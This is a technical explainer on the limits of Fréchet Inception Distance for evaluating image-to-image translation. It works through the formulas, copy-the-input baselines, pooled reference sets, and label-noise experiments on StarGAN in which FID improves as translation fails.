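# Why a low Fréchet Inception Distance does not show that an image translator works

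## What FID measures and what image translation requires

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much one set of images differs from another. Researchers use it mainly to evaluate programs that generate images. They pass a set of generated images and a set of real ones (the reference set) through the same neural network, then compare the averages and the spread of the network's outputs. A lower FID is considered better, and zero means that these statistics match exactly. FID is also the usual score for image-to-image translation, in which a program must turn an image of one kind, such as a street by day, into the corresponding image of another kind, such as the same street at night.

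### Two translation tasks and three requirements

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Image-to-Image Translation*, define the goal as converting an image from a source domain to a target domain while keeping the source's content and adopting the target's style. A generator G takes a source image x and returns G(x), which should pass for a member of the target domain. Developers have matched pairs of inputs and correct outputs to train on for some tasks, but often they do not. For example, nobody has a photograph of the dog that corresponds to a particular cat, so the generator has to learn from separate collections of cat and dog pictures. This is called unpaired translation, and it has no single right answer, since many different dogs could correspond to the same cat.

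Turning an image of a cat into one of a dog requires changing the shape of the snout, the ears and the outline of the face, while the pose, coat colour and background can stay the same. In tissue staining, pathologists usually dye a thin slice of tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the cell nuclei blue-purple and their surroundings pink. Virtual staining replaces the chemistry with a generator that turns an image of the undyed slice into an image of the same slice that looks dyed. Only the colour should change. A nucleus that shifts, vanishes or appears is an error, and possibly a medically serious one. Yoshai and Shaked (2026), who tested their translation method, *PRISM*, on both kinds of problem, call cat to dog a structure-changing task and virtual staining a structure-preserving one.

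Both tasks require the output to look like a real image, belong to the target domain, and correspond to the input. An output can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two. In cat-to-dog translation, a dog with a smeared muzzle may match the input cat in pose and colouring but still look fake. A photograph of an unrelated dog looks real and shows the right species but doesn't correspond to the cat. The original cat photograph, returned unchanged, is real and matches the input exactly but doesn't show a dog.

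The literature usually uses two terms rather than three. In *UVCGAN v2*, Torbunov, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe realism as the overlap between the distributions of translated and target images, and faithfulness as the similarity between each source image and its translation. Realism in this sense combines looking real with belonging to the target domain, so a moderately good realism score can come from sharp, natural pictures of the wrong thing. Classification accuracy, which Pang and colleagues list among the field's metrics, checks the domain separately. A classifier labels the outputs, and the evaluator counts the share assigned to the requested domain.

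### The FID calculation

The FID calculation starts with Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes. FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network's last pooling layer produces for each image, rather than the class labels. Each number gives the strength of one learned visual feature, averaged over the image.

A set of images thus becomes a cloud of points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and two summaries replace the cloud. The mean, m, is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance, C, is a table with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how far each pair of features rises and falls together. With m1 and C1 for the generated set and m2 and C2 for the reference set, the formula is

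FID = ||m1 − m2||² + Tr(C1 + C2 − 2(C1 C2)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the exponent 1/2 stands for a matrix square root. The result is the squared Fréchet distance, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances.

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists of averages. It grows when the outputs, on average, show too much or too little of some feature. If a cat-to-dog generator leaves pointed ears on most of its dogs, the features associated with pointed ears will average higher than among real dogs, and this term will rise.

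The trace term measures how much the two sets differ in variety. For a single feature with standard deviations s1 and s2, it reduces to (s1 − s2)², which is zero when the two sets are equally spread out. If a generator returns the same flawless image of a dog every time, its covariance is zero, and the trace term equals Tr(C2), the entire variance of the real set. The term also depends on how features correlate. If two features each have variance 1 and the same mean in both sets, but their correlation is +0.8 among real images and −0.8 among generated ones, the trace term is 1.6.

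The FID formula does not include the source images. If a translator turns cats into dogs, its outputs could be shuffled so that every dog is paired with the wrong cat, and the FID would not change. FID measures how realistic the outputs are as a set, but not whether each output is faithful to its source.

### Where FID came from, and on what evidence

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, but the paper is mostly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Heusel and colleagues proposed giving the two networks separate learning rates and needed a way to show that the results improved. The established measure, the Inception Score, is high when the Inception network labels each generated image with confidence and the labels vary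 across the set. It uses no statistics of real images, and they designed FID to fix that. They used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", and chose the Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance.

As evidence, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways: Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, salt-and-pepper noise, and the replacement of some faces with ImageNet pictures. Each kind of damage had a zero level and three increasing ones. FID rose at every step, while a distance they derived from the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. This is reasonable evidence that FID tracks visible damage. However, when Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), they found the Inception Score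 steadier than Heusel and colleagues had, and warned that the pattern may depend on small details of the evaluation. Heusel and colleagues also described FID as consistent with human judgment, but they supported this with the same curves, using the severity of the damage in place of human ratings.

The experiment did not include the failure specific to image translators, in which the picture is intact but the requested change is missing. Five of the six disturbances damage the picture itself. Only the contamination with ImageNet images resembles a wrong-domain error, and it mixed arbitrary objects with faces, a much larger difference than that between cats and dogs or between two stains of the same tissue.

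### KID, a second distance on the same features

Papers on translation often report the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) beside FID. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed it in 2018. It uses the same Inception features but fits no Gaussian to them, which they considered sensible because the features are never negative and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. KID starts instead from a similarity between two feature lists x and y,

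k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries and d is the number of features, 2,048. The estimator takes the average similarity between different images within the generated set, adds the average similarity between different images within the real set, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three parts cancel on average. The estimator is unbiased, whereas FID estimates shift with the number of images, and for that reason a KID can come out slightly below zero. The values are small, so authors tend to multiply them by 100 or 1,000.

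Cubing the similarity brings in products of three features at a time, so KID compares skewness as well as mean and covariance. For example, a feature that equals 0 in half the images and 2 in the other half has mean 1 and variance 1. So does a feature with an exponential distribution of mean 1, which is small in most images and large in a few. KID can distinguish these two distributions by their skewness, while FID cannot. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) points out that a cubic kernel compares moments only up to the third order, so a low KID need not mean that the outputs cover the whole real distribution. KID also compares two unordered sets, as FID does, so adding it to a results table provides another measure of realism but does not test whether the translations are faithful.

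### Comparing an output with its own input

Measuring faithfulness requires comparing two individual images. The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this error on a logarithmic scale. For 8-bit images, it equals 10 log10(255² / MSE) decibels, and a higher value means the images are closer.

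Pixel error corresponds poorly to what people see. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of a boat in five ways and tuned each alteration to the same mean squared error of 210, a PSNR of about 24.9 decibels. The version with stretched contrast still looked very good, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions had lost detail for good. Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images in luminance, contrast and structure. If p and q are the mean intensities of the two windows, s and t their standard deviations and r their covariance, then

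SSIM = (2pq + a)(2r + b) / ((p² + q² + a)(s² + t² + b))

with small constants a and b to keep the division stable. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when the images are identical. On the boat pictures SSIM gave 0.99 to a uniform shift in brightness, 0.92 to the stretched contrast, 0.71 to the blur and 0.69 to the compression.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by their activations inside a deep network instead of by their pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) describes the calculation. Both images pass through the network, the activations at each position in several layers are normalised, and the channels are weighted. The differences are then squared, averaged over positions and summed over layers, so identical images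 score zero. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them on which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. On their measure of agreement, human raters scored 73.9%, three networks trained only to classify images scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, pixel distance scored 63.2% and SSIM scored 63.1%. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, a size chosen partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgments. The results therefore support LPIPS as a measure of low-level resemblance, but they are much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a dog is a fair counterpart of a cat. Some papers also compute LPIPS between different outputs as a measure of diversity, where higher is better, so readers need to know which images were compared to interpret an LPIPS figure.

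The last common measure is DINO similarity. DINO is the method Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* to train image networks without labels. They found that the resulting features carry explicit information about the layout of objects in a scene. DINO similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors, and it equals 1 when the images are the same. *ComFusion* (2024), a method for generating pictures of a particular subject, gives the usual reason for choosing these features: a network trained on class labels tends to ignore differences within a class, and DINO does not. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses the measure to check photographs of building sites after adding artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness. In eight subsets, it requires a similarity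 of at least 0.85 between each source photograph and its altered version. It does not apply the rule to heavy rain, rain at night or snow at night, presumably because those conditions change a picture too much. The threshold guards against a ruined scene, but a photograph to which the program had added no snow would score 1 and pass.

The same is true of every measure in this group, because unpaired translation lacks the reference image these measures need. Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to compare a damaged image with its undamaged original, and Pang and colleagues describe PSNR and SSIM as comparisons between a translation and its ground truth, the known correct output. Unpaired translation has no ground truth, so evaluators use the input instead. An output identical to the input then gets the best possible score. For this reason, Yoshai and Shaked do not treat LPIPS, DINO similarity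 or a multi-scale form of SSIM as a measure of quality by itself, since under-translation, changing the input too little to reach the target domain, also produces high values. A high value is mostly desirable in virtual staining, but in cat-to-dog translation it may mean that the output still shows a cat.

Torbunov and colleagues argue that a proper faithfulness metric should measure changes only in features that ought to survive translation, and ignore features that ought to change. In male-to-female translation of portraits, background, facial expression and head position should survive, while hair length should change. Their first attempt at such a metric measures how far facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, move between input and output. This works for human faces but has no obvious equivalent for cat-to-dog translation, where the snout should change. On existing metrics,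 faithfulness and realism can conflict. When Torbunov and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the colours of a shrunken copy of the input, PSNR on cat to dog rose from 15.55 to 18.30 decibels, but FID worsened from 44.76 to 52.48.

### Starting from noise and starting from an image

Heusel and colleagues built FID for generators that construct images from random numbers. Such a generator has to produce everything in a picture of a dog, from the fur texture to the lighting, because its input contains no photograph that it could return. If its outputs match real dog photographs in their Inception statistics, it has learned to produce that match (or has memorised its training images, which is a separate problem). Its task is almost entirely to produce realistic and varied images, so a distance between sets of images is a sensible way to grade it.

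A translator starts from a real image, which already has focus, texture and natural lighting. A test set of a few hundred different cats also supplies variety. Much of what lowers FID therefore comes from the input. If the inputs are left unchanged, their FID mainly reflects the distance between the two domains as Inception-v3 represents them, which is small for some pairs of domains.

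## The score an unchanged image receives

The simplest possible translator returns every image exactly as it received it. Mathematicians call such a function the identity map, and a generator that behaves this way is a copying generator. Its set of outputs is its set of inputs, so the mean and covariance that enter the FID formula as m1 and C1 belong to the source images themselves. If X is the set of test inputs and R is the reference set, then

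FID(copies of X, R) = FID(X, R)

A benchmark's copy baseline is the score obtained by submitting the untranslated inputs as if they were outputs. It depends on which images the benchmark's designers chose as inputs and references, how many of each they took, and how they cropped and resized them. It does not depend on the translator, so anyone can compute it before training a model.

### How far apart two collections lie

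The Fréchet Inception Distance between two collections of real photographs varies widely from pair to pair. *Transferring GANs* (2018) lists several of these distances to help choose a collection for pre-training a generator. Bedrooms and kitchens are 66.54 apart. CelebA is 44.12 from LFW, another collection of faces, and 349.28 from Cityscapes, which contains photographs of German streets. A translator that returned CelebA faces unchanged would therefore score about 44 if the target were LFW and about 349 if it were Cityscapes.

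Even with a single method, the same FID can be an improvement on one benchmark and a decline on another. In *Stitching and dimensionality effects on large artificially generated volume datasets*, von Chamier, Albrecht and Kainmueller (2026) applied CycleGAN to electron-microscope images of cells. CycleGAN uses unpaired images to train two generators in opposite directions, and requires the round trip to restore the original image. One benchmark involved making Jurkat cells, a human immune cell line, look like HeLa cells, a human cancer cell line. The FID between the untranslated sets was 63.93, and under most training settings the models did not improve on it. On another benchmark, which went from rat tissue to human tissue, the untranslated sets had an FID of 56.60 and the best outputs scored between about 30 and 41. An FID of 60 would therefore be slightly better than leaving the images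 unchanged on the Jurkat benchmark, but slightly worse on the rat benchmark. Some saved versions of the three-dimensional rat-to-human generators scored above 100, much worse than the raw rat images.

### A reference set of target images only

To simplify the FID calculation, suppose that Inception-v3 produced only one number per image, a "snout" feature. Among cats it follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and among dogs it follows N(1,1). Measured against a reference set of dogs, copied cats score (0 − 1)² for the means plus (1 − 1)² for the standard deviations, or 1 in total. A perfect translation scores 0, so FID correctly ranks it ahead of the copies.

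Evaluations of unpaired translation commonly use this kind of reference set. *UniCycleFlow* (2026), for example, uses all the target-domain test images as the real set and generates one output for each source-domain test image. Yoshai and Shaked likewise compare their translations of cat test images with dog test images.

In *Image-to-image Mapping with Many Domains by Sparse Attribute Transfer*, Amodio, Assouel and colleagues (2020) trained one generator to recolour photographs of birds into eight domains, one for each primary plumage colour. They argue that measuring image quality is insufficient here because the generator starts with a real image. They want to measure how well the outputs match the target domain, and they call FID "the most appropriate metric" for that purpose.

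This is a good argument against scores that do not use the target domain. The Inception Score of a set of unchanged bird photographs, for instance, is the same whatever colour the user requested. A distance to the target set, however, penalises copying for every difference between the domains that the Inception features capture. Amodio and colleagues also compute FID separately for each target domain and average the results, so an unchanged red bird counts against the generator when the user requested a blue one.

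The argument works well when the domains lie far apart. *Manipulating Medical Image Translation with Manifold Disentanglement* (2020) reports a distance of 219.65 between its computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance (MR) scans, so a generator that returned CT images when asked for MR would score roughly that. Four different splits of the real MR images into two portions gave distances between 15.78 and 33.47. The method's own MR images, which it generated from maps of the anatomy, scored between 14.81 and 22.71, far below the score for copying CT images. *A Domain Translation Framework with an Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a similar gap for ultrasound images of the heart. Four of its five input sets scored between 189.55 and 332.73 before translation, and no translated set scored above 81.22.

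The gap is smaller but still clear in *REGEN* (2025), which makes frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V look like Cityscapes photographs. Its results table includes the unmodified frames, which score 74.49, while three translators score 43.93, 39.62 and 38.30. KID puts the four in the same order. The comparison with the unmodified frames shows that the translators moved them towards the target, and roughly by how much.

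A larger comparison on the same two collections gave mixed results. Richter, Alhaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, tested ten methods, including their own, and reported KID multiplied by 1,000. The unmodified game frames scored 41.44. Six methods did clearly better, with scores from 10.95 to 29.67. Two methods that only adjust colours scored 41.31 and 40.92, too close to the unmodified frames to distinguish given a standard deviation of about 1.5. The remaining two scored worse than the unmodified frames: PhotoWCT, which transfers the style of a chosen photograph, at 56.67, and SPADE at 77.39.

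SPADE is a special case because it builds the whole image from a map that labels each pixel as road, car, sky and so on, without the game frame. Richter and colleagues attribute its poor score partly to this harder task and partly to the difference between street layouts in the game and those in its training data. Still, SPADE scored worse than the unmodified frames, even though the reference set contained only target images and the domains were visibly different. The ranking also depended on the distance used. Richter and colleagues devised a measure that compares image patches with matching content, using features from a different network, VGG. On that measure, SPADE scored better than the unmodified frames at four of the five network depths they tested.

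The copy baseline differs between the two driving papers, even though both compare frames from the same game with the same collection of street photographs. Before multiplication, the KID of the unmodified frames is 0.0796 in *REGEN* and 0.0414 in the work of Richter and colleagues. Since no translator had altered these frames, the difference presumably comes from how the images were chosen and prepared. A translator's score from one paper therefore cannot be compared with the other paper's baseline to judge whether the translator does better than copying.

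### A reference set that mixes both domains

Some evaluators compare the outputs with all their real images, from both domains. This is convenient when one generator handles many attributes, such as hair colour, sex and age, because a single reference set covers them all. But it removes the property that Amodio and colleagues' argument relies on.

In the one-feature example, let the reference set be half cats and half dogs. Its mean is 0.5. Its variance is 1.25, since the gap between the two species adds 0.25 to the variance of 1 within each, and its standard deviation is about 1.118. Copied cats now score

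(0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.118)² ≈ 0.25 + 0.014 = 0.264

and perfectly translated cats, whose mean is 1, score (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.118)², which is also about 0.264. FID cannot tell complete success from complete inaction. It can even prefer something in between. A generator that turned a random half of the cats into perfect dogs and returned the other half unchanged would reproduce the mixture and score 0.

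Evaluators who pool both domains in the reference set often draw the inputs from both too, and ask the translator to turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. Copying every input and translating every input perfectly then both produce half cats and half dogs, so both score 0.

Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, studied the same weakness in generators that make an image of a requested class. They defined a within-class FID, which compares the outputs requested for each class with real images of that class and averages the results over the classes. They also defined a between-class FID, which compares the class averages of the generated set with those of the real set. They proved that the ordinary, pooled FID is never larger than the sum of these two, and concluded that it gives an "optimistic" evaluation. In the cat-and-dog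 example, the pooled FID is 0 for both the copying generator and the perfect swap. The within-class FID is 0 for the perfect swap but 1 for the copying generator, because its images requested as dogs are cats and vice versa.

Benny and colleagues demonstrated the effect by shuffling the labels of a growing share of real handwritten digits. The pooled FID stayed constant even with every label shuffled, while the within-class FID rose. They found the same effect in generators trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of these generators, CGAN and a modified SGAN, had similar pooled FIDs of 4.31 and 4.46. A classifier recognised the requested class in 69.51% of CGAN's images but in only 11.27% of SGAN's, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Their within-class FIDs differed much more, at 7.14 and 17.07. (These FIDs come from a different feature network and a rescaled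 formula, so they are not comparable with those above.) Both generators build images from noise rather than copying an input, but the pooled reference set hides a failure to produce the requested class, just as it does for a copying generator.

*CAFE-GAN* (Kwak, Han and Ko, 2020) includes a table with a measured copy baseline for image editing on a pooled set. The researchers divided the CelebA test set into two halves. Their generator reversed an attribute of every face in one half, for example adding a fringe to people without one and removing it from people with one, and they compared the results with the other half. Because the halves were separate, an output could not score better by resembling its own input in the reference set. Requiring a change in every image was meant to make the FID meaningful.

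Neither precaution stops unchanged images from scoring well, since both halves of the test set contain the same mix of faces. The row for real images, presumably the unedited half, has an average FID of 3.03. All four editors score worse than this, with averages of 8.44 for CAFE-GAN and 10.06, 17.49 and 20.57 for its three competitors. Kwak and colleagues also ran a classifier on edited faces, which found the requested attribute in 85.64% of CAFE-GAN's outputs on average, and in 63.72% to 81.54% for two of the competitors. These results are evidence that the editors changed the images, which the FID scores could not provide.

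Reversing an attribute in every image raises the FID when the attribute is rare, even if every edit succeeds. In the one-feature example, suppose that a share p of the pool has the attribute. After a perfect reversal, the share among the outputs is 1 − p, and the FID is (1 − 2p)². This is zero for an even split but 0.64 for p = 0.1, while copying scores 0 in both cases. Few people in CelebA are bald, so an editor that carries out every request for baldness will produce a much larger share of bald people than the reference set has. CAFE-GAN had a worse FID for baldness (13.73) than for moustaches (5.47), although the classifier found the requested attribute in 79.03% of the baldness edits and only 40.13% of the moustache edits. A moustache covers less of the picture than a scalp, which may account for much of the difference in FID.

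In *Label-Noise Robust Multi-Domain Image-to-Image Translation*, Kaneko and Harada (2019) avoid this handicap by giving each test face the attributes of another test face, so every attribute keeps its natural frequency. But their reference set is still pooled, and on CelebA they saw FID improve as wrong training labels made StarGAN, a face translator, change its inputs less and less.

### Why part of the change can score best

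Going back to a reference set of dogs only does not fully solve the problem, because real generators leave marks of their own. They blur fur, repeat textures or add faint grids. Suppose that Inception-v3 has a second feature, "texture", which is independent of the snout feature and follows N(0,1) among real cats and real dogs alike. A full translation moves the snout feature from 0 to 1, as it should, but its artefacts also shift the texture feature from 0 to e. Suppose further that a generator can make any fraction t of the change, and that the artefacts grow in proportion. Its outputs then have an average snout value of t and an average texture value of te, with unchanged variances. Their distance from the real dogs is

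FID(t) = (1 − t)² + t²e²

where (1 − t)² is the cost of the change still missing and t²e² is the cost of the artefacts. Setting the derivative, −2(1 − t) + 2te², to zero gives the lowest score at

t = 1 / (1 + e²)

and the score there is e² / (1 + e²). The table gives the results for strong artefacts (e = 2) and mild ones (e = 0.5). The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real generator.

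| Fraction of the change made (t) | FID for e = 2 | FID for e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copying) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 (full translation) | 4.00 | 0.25 |

With strong artefacts, the best score is 0.8, for a generator that makes one fifth of the change. Copying scores 1 and full translation scores 4. Any generator that makes more than two fifths of the change does worse than one that makes none. With mild artefacts, full translation easily beats copying, but stopping at four fifths is better still. For any e above zero, stopping somewhat short of full translation gives a better score than completing it. Near full translation, leaving out a little of the change adds almost nothing to the score, because the missing part is small and the formula squares it. The artefacts' contribution falls by more, roughly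 in proportion to the part left out. A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest FID may therefore choose one that under-translates.

The assumption that artefacts grow with the size of the change is plausible for blur or distortion around the edited parts, but it may not always hold. If the network left the same texture shift of 2 however little it edited the image, its best possible score would be 4, from full translation, while copying the input would still score 1.

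The example also shows when the defence of FID by Amodio and colleagues holds. Suppose the snout averages of cats and dogs differ by d instead of 1. The best fraction of the change becomes d² / (d² + e²), copying scores d², and full translation scores e². For d = 10 and e = 2, copying scores 100, full translation scores 4, and the optimum lies at about 96% of the change, so there is almost no incentive to under-translate. The defence therefore depends on the distance between the domains relative to the damage the generator does. CT and MR scans are far enough apart for FID to expose copying clearly. The Jurkat and HeLa images may be an opposite case, because most of the trained models failed to reduce the gap of 63.93 between them, although poor training alone could also produce that result.

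The distance d between the domains is measured in Inception features, so it may not match what a user cares about. Glasses occupy a small part of a portrait, and a change in a few cell nuclei occupies a small part of a tissue image, so d may be small even when that change is the whole purpose of the translation.

Photographs of differently coloured birds are probably another close pair, since they share shapes, poses and backgrounds. Amodio and colleagues' generator also computes a mask that sets how much of the generated image and how much of the original photograph to use in each part of the picture. Its average FID was 50.7, against 76.4 for the best competing model. The mask may have lowered the FID by preventing artefacts while the colour changed fully, or by keeping too much of the original colour. Their results table has no row for the untranslated photographs, and a reader cannot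 tell from the FIDs alone how much of the advantage came from recolouring the birds.

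## Faces with wrong labels: FID improves as translation stops

In 2019, Kaneko and Harada retrained StarGAN, which translated faces well, on photographs with deliberately falsified labels. The more labels they falsified, the less the generator changed its inputs, and its FID on CelebA improved. The photographs, network and scoring stayed the same, so the result cannot come from differences between methods.

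The two researchers wanted to build a translator that tolerates wrong labels, not to test FID. Large collections often contain wrong labels. In FER, a set of facial expression images from web searches, only about 65% of the labels are correct.

### StarGAN's three losses

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) trains a single generator to translate among many domains. Training a separate generator for each direction would require k(k − 1) generators for k domains, or 12 for four domains. StarGAN's generator takes an image x and a label c for the requested domain, such as "blond" or "female", and returns an image G(x, c). Training reduces a weighted sum of three penalties, called losses.

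The adversarial loss trains the translator to produce realistic images, because it falls as the outputs become harder for the discriminator to tell from photographs. The part of the discriminator used for this loss receives the image without the requested label, so a realistic face can lower the loss even if it doesn't match the label.

The classification loss is meant to make the generator produce the requested change. The discriminator has a second output, a classifier trained on real photographs and their labels to estimate the probability of each domain. The generator's loss is −log P(c | G(x, c)), which is large when the classifier assigns a low probability to the requested domain, c.

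The cycle consistency loss preserves the rest of the face through the same kind of round trip as in CycleGAN. The generator translates its own output back, using the original label c′, and the loss is the absolute difference from the original image:

||x − G(G(x, c), c′)||₁

Choi and colleagues gave the classification loss a weight of 1 and the cycle loss a weight of 10. A generator that copies its input has zero cycle loss, and it also does well on the adversarial loss because its outputs are real photographs. Only the classification loss penalises copying, and that loss depends on the training labels.

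### How wrong labels favour copying

Kaneko and Harada used five CelebA labels: black, blond and brown hair, gender, and age. They flipped each label independently with a probability of 30% or 45%. At 50%, a two-valued label would carry no information.

Noisy labels weaken the classification loss. Suppose the classifier has learned exactly how often each label accompanies each kind of face. At 45% noise, it gives a man's face a 55% probability of the label "male" and a 45% probability of "female". If the requested label is "female", an unchanged man's face has a loss of −ln 0.45, about 0.80, while a perfect translation has a loss of −ln 0.55, about 0.60. Translating the face therefore lowers the loss by only 0.20, compared with about 4.6 for clean labels and a classifier that is 99% certain.

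The cycle loss can easily outweigh a loss reduction of 0.20. StarGAN's pixel values run from −1 to 1, and its cycle loss has a weight of 10. If the cycle loss is an average over pixels, it adds 0.20 when the restored face differs from the original by an average of 0.02, one hundredth of the range.

Wrong labels also corrupt the cycle loss. Kaneko and Harada give the example of a happy face labeled "sad". After changing the expression, the generator is given the label "sad" and has to reproduce the original happy face. When this happens often, the label is a poor guide to the original face, so the generator can restore that face more reliably if it never removes the smile.

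The paper's own model, RMIT, replaces this loss with a "virtual" cycle. It translates a face to a chosen label, then translates the result to another label and back, and compares the two generated images that share the first label. The training program chooses every label in this loop, so the loop uses none of the wrong labels in the data. But a generator that copies its input still gets zero loss, so the virtual cycle still favors copying.

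### How the experiment scored the outputs

To measure target accuracy, Kaneko and Harada trained a separate classifier on correctly labelled photographs and translated every test image to a domain other than its own. A generator that copies its input should therefore score close to 0%.

To compute FID, they translated each test image with another test image's labels and used all the real training images together as the reference set. Sometimes the borrowed labels matched the face's own, so the image needed no change.

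### Results on CelebA

The table gives the median of three training runs for each setting.

| Model | Labels flipped | Accuracy, hair colour | Accuracy, gender | Accuracy, age | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | none | 88.0% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 10.6 |
| StarGAN | 30% | 63.6% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 9.8 |
| StarGAN | 45% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 3.7 |
| RMIT | none | 89.5% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 14.0 |
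| RMIT | 30% | 68.5% | 83.2% | 65.8% | 14.8 |
| RMIT | 45% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 31.5% | 6.9 |

With clean labels, StarGAN carried out about nine requests in ten and had an FID of 10.6. At 45% label noise, it carried out fewer than one in ten for hair colour and gender, and its FID fell to 3.7. The copy baseline for this benchmark, a generator that converts nothing, has an FID of 1.1. A developer going by FID alone would choose the version trained on nearly useless labels over the one that works, and would choose no translation at all over either. Kaneko and Harada concluded that "a nonconversion model is preferable in terms of the FID in this dataset".

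The comparison between models at 45% noise is also misleading. RMIT carried out about twice as many hair-colour and gender requests as StarGAN, although four in five still failed. Its FID was nevertheless worse, at 6.9 against StarGAN's 3.7. In the sample images, StarGAN's outputs are nearly copies of the inputs, while RMIT makes more visible changes, which leave traces that raise its FID.

However, a generator that fails to make the requested change can still damage the picture, so low accuracy does not guarantee a good FID. Another version of RMIT used a second discriminator to judge faces that the generator had translated twice. At 45% noise, it had the lowest accuracy of all for hair colour (6.0%), gender (3.3%) and age (22.1%), but also the worst FID, 11.2.

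### Results on facial expressions

The experiments on expressions are more extensive and less tidy. The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) contains 4,824 photographs of 67 people, each showing eight expressions. Kaneko and Harada trained six variants of StarGAN and RMIT under 19 conditions, five times each, and reported medians. A wrong label could be any of the other seven expressions under symmetric noise, but was always the next expression in the list under asymmetric noise.

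They also tried two known remedies for wrong labels. Forward correction adjusts the classification loss using the probabilities that each label turns into each other label, which the developer must know. Co-teaching trains two classifiers side by side and uses them to discard examples that seem mislabelled. The table shows results for StarGAN with clean labels and with 75% symmetric noise, including KID multiplied by 100.

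| Training of StarGAN | Target accuracy | FID | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 92.1% | 16.3 | 0.91 |
| 75% noise, no remedy | 0.2% | 20.8 | 1.36 |
| 75% noise, forward correction | 0.7% | 14.5 | 0.73 |
| 75% noise, co-teaching | 2.8% | 46.8 | 3.51 |

Without a remedy, FID worsened from 16.3 to 20.8 as translation failed, the opposite of the CelebA result. But it barely distinguished the failed translator from a working one. RMIT with clean labels had an accuracy of 92.8% and an FID of 20.1, only 0.7 lower than that of the translator that almost never produced the requested expression.

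With forward correction at 75% noise, StarGAN repeats the CelebA pattern. Its FID of 14.5 is the lowest in the RaFD study, tied with a variant that relabels the training images, and both models had an accuracy of 0.7%. In the sample images, the generator returns faces almost unchanged. The forward-corrected model also scores better than the successful one on KID and on Inception Score (2.12 against 2.03, higher is better). Forward correction did work under 45% asymmetric noise, where the errors follow a simple pattern, keeping accuracy at 90.6% with an FID of 16.4.

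Co-teaching did badly on both measures. Its outputs had blurring artefacts and the wrong expressions, and Kaneko and Harada suggest that discarding so many examples kept the generator from learning the full range of faces. The three failures at 75% noise have FIDs of 14.5, 20.8 and 46.8, one below and two above the 16.3 for successful translation. FID distinguished clean copies from damaged ones but did not show whether the expression had changed.

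The CelebA copying score of 1.1 does not apply to RaFD. The RaFD test set has only about 480 images, too few for a stable estimate of the covariance of 2,048 features, so even untouched photographs would probably score well above 1.

Across all 114 combinations of variant and condition, FID had a rank correlation of 0.958 with KID but only 0.440 in absolute value with target accuracy. KID, which is computed on the same features as FID, therefore added little information beyond FID, while target accuracy added a good deal.

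During training at 50% symmetric label noise without a remedy, StarGAN's built-in classifier did best on unseen photographs early on, then got worse as it memorised wrong labels. Translation accuracy also peaked early and then fell, but FID kept improving. A developer who kept the version with the lowest FID would have passed over earlier versions that translated more faces correctly.

Noise from real annotators had a milder effect. FER+ contains the same images as FER, with labels decided by a majority vote of ten people. When Kaneko and Harada trained StarGAN on the original FER labels instead of the FER+ ones, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 65.5%, but its FID worsened only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8.

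### What target accuracy can and cannot detect

Target accuracy exposes copying because it depends on the requested label, which the FID calculation doesn't use. Choi and colleagues used a similar check in 2017, before FID became routine in this field. Their expression classifier mislabelled 0.45% of real RaFD photographs and 2.12% of StarGAN's translations. They also asked paid participants to choose among four methods based on how realistic the images looked, whether the requested change had been made and whether the person's identity was preserved. StarGAN received 66.2% of the votes for hair colour.

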